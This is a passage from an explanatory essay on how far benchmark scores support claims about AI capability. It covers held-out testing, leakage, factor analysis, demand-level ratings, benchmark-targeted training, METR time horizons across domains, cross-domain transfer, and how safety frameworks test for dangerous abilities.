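2. Using only the other 24 models, standardise the scores and calculate a new mathematics score from Benchmarks 1, 3 and 4. If the score comes from a factor analysis or an item response model, this means refitting everything.
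3. Fit a regression on the same 24 models that predicts their Benchmark 2 scores from their mathematics scores.
4. Use the regression to predict how the other six models did on Benchmark 2, and record the errors.
5. Repeat with a different six until every model has had a turn outside the fit.
6. Run the same steps with a general index, such as the average of all the remaining benchmarks in every domain, and compare the errors.

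The comparison in the last step is essential because better models tend to do better at everything. The test provides evidence of a separate mathematical ability only if the mathematics score predicts Benchmark 2 more accurately than the general index does, for example to within 3 points when the index gets within about 5.

Leakage invalidates the test by letting information about the held-out results into the prediction. Suppose scores on four benchmarks are uncorrelated. Each benchmark has a correlation of zero with the average of the other three, but 0.5 with the average of all four, because that average includes its own scores. An evaluator who forgets to exclude the held-out benchmark from the average would therefore find a relationship where none exists.

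Other leaks are harder to notice. Factor loadings estimated from all thirty models already reflect the six whose scores the evaluator is trying to predict. If the same model is run at two reasoning settings, one run may land in the training set and the other in the test set, so the regression is tested on scores close to those it was fitted to. And if Benchmark 3 reuses items from Benchmark 2, removing Benchmark 2 leaves the reused items in the data.

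### Matching the test to the claim

The evaluator should leave out the kind of thing to which the claim extends.

| Claim | What to leave out |
|---|---|
| Model A would do as well on more items like those in Benchmark 1 | Individual items |
| Model A is better than Model B at mathematics | Whole benchmarks |
| These benchmarks also predict how a new developer's models will do | Whole families of models |
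| They will still predict performance next year | Every model released after a cut-off date |

A method can pass an easy version of the test and fail a harder one. Random items from the same benchmark share authors, format and scoring rule, so leaving some out can't reveal a fault that affects the whole benchmark. A random split of models has a similar weakness, because it puts older and newer models on both sides, while a forecast has to extend the pattern to models more capable than any in the data. Kearns predicted the highest scores on each omitted subtask, which is closer to a forecast in this respect than a random split would have been.

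### One factor, but better predictions from three

A held-out test and a factor analysis can lead to different conclusions about the same benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu ran both on scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Zhu kept 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

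Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In the last two, an agent serves a simulated customer. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure something that a general index does not, and set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own in Zhu's factor analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' common variance, and scores on it rose with release date ($R^2 = 0.505$). After Zhu removed the effect of release date, parallel analysis supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge.

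Zhu then left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors estimated from them accounted for 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The interval for τ²-Bench alone included zero. The reduction was 0.038 when Zhu kept one configuration per model, so near-copies of models don't explain it.

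Both results can be right because the two tests have very different thresholds. In the unadjusted scores, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second eigenvalue would have needed to exceed 1.57, nearly two thirds of that remainder, to pass parallel analysis, but it was only 0.91, or 7.6% of the total variance. A pattern that weak does not count as a factor under this rule, but it can still make predictions a little more accurate.

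The better predictions are also not evidence of a separate economic ability, because the three factors improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The average gain across those eight was slightly larger, at 0.048, so the single index leaves out something about nearly every benchmark in the set. Zhu also kept the other economic benchmarks as predictors, and so could predict GDPval partly from Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

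The choice of prediction method matters even more. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and another linear method gave almost the same gain. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. With these methods, the three factors predicted worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks, raising the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively.

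Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made smaller errors with either set of predictors. That is reasonable with only 96 configurations, since a tree approximates a weighted sum with yes-or-no splits, which takes more data than estimating the weights directly. But Zhu's plan didn't specify a method for this comparison, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new models with the method fixed beforehand.

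An evaluator with similar results could justify reporting the economic benchmarks separately, because a single index loses some information about them. But the results don't support saying that one model has more "economic ability" than another at the same general level.

### Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

Zhu's test used only one leaderboard. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether four well-known commonsense benchmarks predict results on other tasks that seem to need common sense. They tested 23 open models from six families on the original benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and working out what a speaker is indirectly asking for. They also used three control benchmarks, on grammar, science questions, and mathematics and logic, to help account for general capability.

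The raw correlations were strong for only a few tasks, most clearly False Beliefs, in which a model has to keep track of what someone wrongly believes, and TRIP, which is about physical changes in short stories. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the control benchmarks, and corrected for multiple tests, no correlation remained significant. This is weak evidence that the correlations are zero, since 23 models is a small sample for an analysis with so many variables.

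They also left out each model family in turn, fitted a regression on the other five, and predicted the missing family's scores. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which here is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. On False Beliefs, adding the best set of commonsense scores to model size and the control benchmarks raised $R^2$ from −0.28 to 0.48. On TRIP, it raised $R^2$ from 0.04 to 0.45.

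Commonsense scores helped predict these two tasks for unfamiliar families of models. On four other tasks, they helped less or helped under only one of two scoring rules. On the remaining two, recognising sarcasm and recognising a speaker's emotion, every version of the regression had a negative $R^2$. Some of these failures may be due to the tasks themselves. The emotion test had only 31 items, so a model's score could easily be off by 9 points by chance, and no benchmark could predict it well.

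The benchmarks' labels were a poor guide to which tasks the benchmarks would predict. If "social" and "physical" common sense were distinct abilities, a social benchmark should predict social tasks better than physical ones. Overall, though, pairs with matching labels had lower correlations than pairs with different labels. Researchers had revised some benchmarks to remove flawed items or reword the originals, but the revised versions didn't predict the other tasks any better. Correcting a benchmark is still worthwhile, but doing so doesn't show that the scores are a better measure of ability in the wider domain.

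Gevers and Daelemans tested models from 2022 to 2024 and scored every task by which answer option the model gave the highest probability. Current models that write out their reasoning might show a different pattern. For the models tested, a high commonsense score supported a claim about a few related tasks but not about common sense in general.

### Predicting single items from their demands

Evaluators can also group items by what they require instead of by benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) do this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate each item on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the item is and how much work it involves.

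GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 items, its ratings agreed well with a human consensus, though the human raters were five of the paper's authors. The ratings showed that many benchmarks test something other than what their creators intended. Zhou and colleagues expected a good benchmark to contain a wide range of levels on the abilities it was meant to measure and low levels on everything else. None of the 20 met both conditions. For example, the items from a civil service exam were meant to test logical reasoning, but only the knowledge they required varied enough to meet the first condition.

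To build an ability profile, Zhou and colleagues run a model on all the items. For each scale, they keep the items on which no other demand is higher and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

The small model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical item has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, and a single "mathematics" score would average the two results without explaining the difference. The model's ability profile also depends only on its own answers, so it stays the same when other models are added, whereas factors or an index such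 as the ECI can change.

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with random forests, not with these profiles. For each of 15 models, they trained a forest to predict success on an item from the item's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess. They judged the predictions by AUC, as Desai and colleagues did, and by calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

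| Left out of training | Average AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Predicting success from a model's average accuracy gives an AUC of 0.5, because every item gets the same probability. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on the text of the questions. It did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks, and on unseen benchmarks it fell much more than the ratings' AUC did. So the ratings seem to contain information that carries over to new material. But with an AUC of 0.75, the predictions still put about a quarter of success–failure pairs in the wrong order.

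The random forest never uses the ability profile, so its accuracy is more direct evidence for the ratings than for a statement such as "this model has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3". The AUC figures also cover many tasks at once, so some of the accuracy may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, and predictions within a single benchmark could be worse.

Zhou and colleagues removed about a quarter of their original items, mostly because GPT-4o flagged them as flawed or because two language models graded GPT-4o's answers differently. Ambiguous or hard-to-grade work is therefore underrepresented. The rated items are also text only, and few have a demand of 5 or more, so ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations.

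The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they developed this version, and they want other researchers to help extend it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the ratings to predict, before a model answers, how likely the model is to fail.

An evaluator could rate how much quantitative reasoning and scientific knowledge each item in the four mathematics benchmarks requires, then compare Model A's and Model B's success rates at each level of quantitative reasoning. If Model A's lead came entirely from items that need a lot of scientific knowledge, it would be wrong to describe Model A as "better at mathematics".

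### Training that targets a benchmark

A held-out test shows that scores on some tasks predicted scores on others for the models studied. A sound domain-level claim can still become false, mainly when a developer trains a new model specifically for a benchmark's tasks. Even if the model never sees a test item, practice on thousands of similar tasks can raise its benchmark score without improving its performance in the rest of the domain.

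Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, looked for this effect in seven public models that developers had made by further training general models on examples of agents fixing reported bugs, the kind of task in SWE-bench Verified. They tested the models from before and after this training on four other coding tests. Three used code from Django, the software project that supplies 46% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. In one the models had to write a missing piece of code, in another complete a half-written piece, and in the third repair a broken one. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

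The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from the developers' own reports.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
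| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

All seven models improved by 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the four other tests, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10, and no model improved on all four. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each test had about 350 items and each model attempted each item once. But if the training had improved coding ability in general, we would expect mostly gains, especially on code from the same project.

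An average can hide the fact that a gain comes from a single benchmark. Across all five tests, Skywork-SWE averaged 5.3 points higher than its starting model, so a domain score based on a plain mean would show clear progress in coding. Without SWE-bench Verified, it averaged 1.1 points lower than its starting model.

Shibaev and colleagues repeated the experiment, doing the training themselves. They made three copies of each of two models and trained one on writing, one on completion and one on repair. All six copies improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tests, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5.

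Some of the losses have more to do with answer format than with programming. Across the three Django tests, models got some items right before training and wrong afterwards, and 47% of these failed because the test software couldn't read or run the answer properly. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its code in tags meant for an agent. Most of the other 53% had mistakes in the code itself. A format failure still matters to someone who wants to use the model for a different task, but a better prompt might fix it.

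Shibaev and colleagues also tested the models outside the setting they were trained for, without a scaffold, so the models couldn't open files or run commands. When they gave SWE-agent-LM-32B its scaffold and ten steps to write the missing code, it succeeded on 39.6% of items, compared with 8.6% for its starting model. So the training did teach the model a useful skill, how to work as an agent. But the starting model got 64.1% with no scaffold at all, and the trained model needed 75 steps inside the scaffold to reach 63.5%. It is therefore fair to claim that the trained model is better at working through this scaffold, but not that it is better at coding.

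These are small models trained for a narrow purpose. Shibaev and colleagues accept that successive generations of leading models have improved across many kinds of coding, which is stronger evidence of general progress. Large developers train on many types of task at once, so their models are less likely to lose other skills in this way. However, they may also have trained their models for most of the well-known benchmarks in a domain, in which case leaving one out would not reveal the problem.

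An evaluator should therefore ask what a developer trained for, and include some tasks that the developer could not have anticipated. Suppose the developer of Model B trained it on competition problems like those in Benchmark 2. That could explain why Model A's lead is smallest there. Without Benchmark 2, the average lead rises from 5.0 to 5.7 points, but no other benchmark covers geometry or combinatorics, so the evaluator needs newly written problems on those topics before claiming that Model A is better at them.

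## Extending a claim from one domain to another

A firm that needs a model for accounting might buy Model A because it beats Model B at mathematics. The firm could be expecting any of three things: that Model A will also beat Model B at accounting (ranking), that it will get about 70% of accounting tasks right, as it did with the mathematics problems (level), or that the next generation of models will improve as fast at accounting as at mathematics (rate of progress). Each of these claims can be true when the others are false.

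The figures below are invented time horizons, in minutes. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

| | Model K (2025) | Model L (2025) | Model M (2026) | Model N (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 50 | 240 | 200 |
| Web browsing | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Statistics | 50 | 60 | 200 | 240 |
| Translation | 180 | 150 | 240 | 200 |

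Web browsing has the same ranking of models as programming and the same fourfold growth in a year, but its horizons are one-fiftieth as long. Statistics matches programming in level and growth, but a buyer who used the programming results to choose between the two 2026 models would pick the wrong one for statistics. Translation matches programming in model ranking and 2026 level, but its best horizon grew by only a third.

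Correlations between benchmarks are evidence only about how models rank, because they ignore how high the scores are. Even rankings can differ between domains. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires written for people. The rankings did not match the models' behavior on related tasks, and for sexism and racism they ran the opposite way.

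Claims about level or rate also need a common unit. A 5-point rise on a legal test may represent a very different amount of improvement than a 5-point rise on a mathematics test. Epoch's domain scores share a scale, but they can't be used to compare progress between domains because Epoch estimates difficulty from the AI models' own results. The most developed candidate for a common unit is the time humans take to complete a task, which is measured independently of the models.

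### How a time horizon is estimated

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which METR applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, and pay skilled people to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where nobody produced a usable time, an expert estimates one.
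2. Run the model on every task several times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the familiar S-shape from item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks $\beta$ averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. Bengio and colleagues report nearly the same ratio for the most capable systems in their survey, which had a 50% success rate on tasks of just over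 two hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of 25 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people who were timed were new to each task, so two hours is closer to what a new employee would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. A thousand one-hour problems done in a row still count as one-hour tasks.

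Human time is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew only how long a task takes a person would have had little idea which third it belonged to.

### METR's comparison across domains

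In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and some self-driving car data. Few of these included properly timed human attempts, so METR took human times from whatever sources it could find.

| Domain | Source of results | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
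| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | One researcher timing himself on 28 problems |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times per question |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld | Length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| Self-driving | Tesla drivers' reports | Distance between interventions, converted at assumed speeds |
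| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video |

Science questions, competition mathematics and both kinds of programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with some longer, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use (operating a desktop and using websites) were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use is about two years behind, which is also METR's estimate.

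These results are evidence that capability improved at a similar rate across the domains, but also strong evidence that its level differed. Someone who had seen only the software results could have predicted roughly how fast computer use would improve, but would have been wrong by a factor of 40 or more about what models could do at the time. Some rates also differed. The self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, while the horizon for one set of competition mathematics problems doubled about every three months.

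The size of the computer-use gap is uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only each model's overall score, so it could not estimate $\beta$ and assumed its usual value of 0.6. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model gets 5% right. The model's horizon is 20 seconds if $\beta$ is 0.6 and nearly two minutes if $\beta$ is 1.2. The assumption matters much less when scores are close to 50%.

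A single weakness may also have produced much of the gap. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. Fixing the clicking might close a large part of the gap in one release, which a trend line fitted to earlier models would not have predicted. Inaccurate clicking is a less convincing explanation for WebArena, the website benchmark, because agents there could read the page's underlying structure.

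The method fails in domains where longer tasks are not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this number means little because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it. METR therefore left out benchmarks on which the slope, $\beta$, was below 0.25 for most models. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor measure of difficulty, since OpenAI's o1 succeeded about as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

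The sample probably favours domains where AI is improving quickly. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and people may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. The similar growth rates are therefore much stronger evidence about other tasks that a program can score than about either of those jobs.

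### What changed in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the software suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some old ones. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so a different sample of tasks from one domain was enough to move a horizon by half or more.

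The trend changed less. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though both versions used the same estimates for the oldest models. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. If every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time is unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

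An error in task times that grows with the length of the task affects the horizon's measured growth rate. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the 16-hour tasks really take people eight hours, the horizon doubled three times instead of four, and each doubling took more than five months. This is a real possibility because people had produced usable times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more. The other times are estimates.

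In March, METR examined how much its results depend on its modeling choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Excluding public tasks reduced this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR also calculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. Although this credited the model with more successes than it had, the horizon fell to nine hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

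METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The uncertainty was larger for Opus 4.6 because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

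A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

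Computer-use horizons were a minute or two in 2025, while software horizons were over an hour, so the two were doubling over different ranges of task length. Computer-use tasks may also have ranges where doubling is easier, at different lengths than software tasks do. Because doubling time measures only growth in task length, the two domains can have the same doubling time without improving equally fast in any deeper sense.

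Newer estimates outside software are scarce. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a paper from November 2026, still relies on METR's 2025 comparison for its figure of 40 to 100 times.

According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, few benchmarks include data on how long their tasks take people. Even with those data, a method that relies on human time may not work in every domain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They suggest that robotics may need some other measure of difficulty.

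### From checkable tasks to judgement

The most recent evidence compares work that a program can check with work that needs judgement, a distinction that cuts across subjects. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

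A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that tasks with less checkable answers may not have had the same speed-up. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, notes that developers were openly training for cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which made up most of the longer tasks in METR's suite at the time. METR's trend therefore might not hold for work they weren't training for.

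A large gap can appear even within one domain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because it sets extrapolations against company data that METR did not collect. But if it is even approximately right, moving from benchmark tasks to a company's own research can shorten the horizon almost as much as moving from software to computer use did in 2025.

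### Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers can directly test whether improvement in one domain causes improvement in another by training a model on one domain alone, such as mathematics, and evaluating it on the others.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other domains. The researchers first surveyed more than 20 open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. For most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over. But these models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems with two different methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning,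 it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right.

The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Plausibly, reinforcement learning strengthens methods the model already has, whereas imitation replaces some of them with another model's. This makes claims harder to judge, because two models with the same mathematics score can differ in how far the skill extends, depending on a training method that outsiders may not know.

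For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues assembled about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on problems from other domains, but they needed training problems from the same domain to improve much at logic, simulation or tables. The researchers attribute this difference to pre-training, which exposes models to much more mathematics, code and science than logic, simulation and tables.

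If that explanation is right, transfer is strongest between domains that are well represented in the training text, which also have the most benchmarks. An evaluator who tests transfer between mathematics and code could then overestimate transfer to a less familiar domain. Transfer can also fail between closely related tasks, as it mostly did between Shibaev and colleagues' coding tasks.

The controlled experiments used open models much smaller than the leading ones, and both Huan's and Cheng's groups worked with Alibaba's Qwen family. Larger models with broader training may transfer more and lose less. The experiments do establish that training in one domain sometimes improves performance in another and sometimes harms it, so nobody can assume the direction of the effect without testing it. Every reward depended on a check, so the experiments provide no evidence about tasks without checkable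 answers. Bengio and colleagues also say it is unclear how far gains will generalise to domains where training data is scarce or performance is hard to assess.

### Whether more domains establish generality

Reynolds argues that testing a model in more domains broadens the evidence but doesn't supply a rule for extending a claim beyond the domains tested. As with his legal questions, good results in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning fit more than one description. The model may have a general ability, or one limited to short tasks with fixed inputs, familiar interfaces and no user to deal with. One long task with a user who keeps changing the instructions would do more to distinguish between these possibilities than a fifth benchmark of the same kind.

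Extending a claim across domains is a practical problem because models perform unevenly. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged", meaning that systems fail at some tasks that look easier than ones they do well. In the studies they review, a pop-up advertisement on a website could make an agent fail its whole task. Models in one study correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Success in a list of domains, however long, therefore doesn't let us infer that a model can do tasks that look easier. We can often make that inference about people, since anyone who can answer graduate-level science questions can surely close a pop-up.

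The best reply to Reynolds is that scores in different domains correlate. If models that are ahead in ten domains have usually been ahead in an eleventh, that is evidence about a twelfth. Reynolds accepts that correlation is stronger evidence than a count of domains, but he limits it to the models and tasks in the sample. That limit is serious if Epoch's "contingent" explanation is right, because the correlation is then weak evidence about a domain that no developer has paid to improve.

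Correlation between benchmarks is also least useful for comparing close rivals, where buyers most want help. Epoch found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a model that leads another by one standard deviation on the first benchmark has about a 74% chance of leading on the second. If the lead is only a quarter of a standard deviation, the chance falls to about 57%.

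Reynolds doesn't rule out extending claims beyond the tasks tested. One study might show that benchmark scores predict results on real tasks for several independently built systems, and another might show that those results predict the quality of finished work at several sites. If the second study samples the cases that the first one covered, the two can together support the claim that benchmark scores predict the quality of finished work, but only within the range that the combined evidence covers.

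The firm choosing a model for accounting can often test accounting directly instead of inferring from another domain. A hundred representative tasks would give Model A's level to within about 9 points, which no number of mathematics benchmarks could do. Ranking the two models takes more tasks: if their mistakes were unrelated, the firm would need nearly 700 to distinguish a 5-point lead from chance. For a close comparison, it may therefore have to rely partly on results from other domains. To estimate the rate of progress, it would have to run at least two generations of models on the same tasks, which must be hard enough that the newer generation doesn't solve them all.

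## Using domain claims in decisions about risk and deployment

A firm that tests Model A on accounting wants evidence that the model can do the work, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often needs evidence that it can't do something, such as guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

### Ruling an ability in or out

One sound demonstration can show that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network that it has never seen, it can carry out that kind of attack, whatever it scored on other cybersecurity tests. The evaluator has to check that the success was genuine, for instance that the solution wasn't in the training data. One success doesn't show how often the model would succeed elsewhere, but a developer worried about attacks may not need to know that.

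A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one. The model may have refused, lacked a tool, been given a poor prompt or failed by chance, and it might succeed with a different approach. Ruling out an ability therefore takes tests that cover the domain and a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation.

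Luck alone is hard to exclude. Suppose a model fails in all of $n$ independent attempts at an attack. The highest success rate $p$ that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 100 attempts, $p$ is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore gives little reassurance if attempts are easy to make and the attacker can tell when one has worked.

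The test faults that matter most also depend on whether the claim is that a model has an ability or lacks it. Leaked test items raise scores, so they weaken the claim that a model has an ability, but failure even on leaked items is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Refusals, wrong answer keys and awkward answer formats lower scores, so they matter more when the claim is that a model can't do something. Once a model saturates a proxy test with a near-perfect score, the test can no longer help to show that the model is safe, though the score may not prove that it is dangerous.

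### How safety frameworks define and test risk domains

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance the abilities that would require extra precautions. They include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the developers that belong to this industry body, the usual risk domains are:

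- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- autonomous AI research and development

Each domain has one or more thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks require particular safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

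The forum describes three common kinds of assessment. Each could wrongly clear a model for a different reason.

| Assessment | What evaluators do | How it could miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | The new model has improved only at a narrow, dangerous skill |
| Bottleneck | Test steps that experts think stop most attackers, such as laboratory work | The experts picked the wrong steps |
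| Threat simulation | Have novices attempt a safe version of the attack, with and without the model | The trial is too small, or too unlike a real attack |

A relative assessment takes little work and can usually clear a model that is well behind the leaders. If it can't, developers may assess bottlenecks and then run a simulation, though they often do several kinds of assessment at once.

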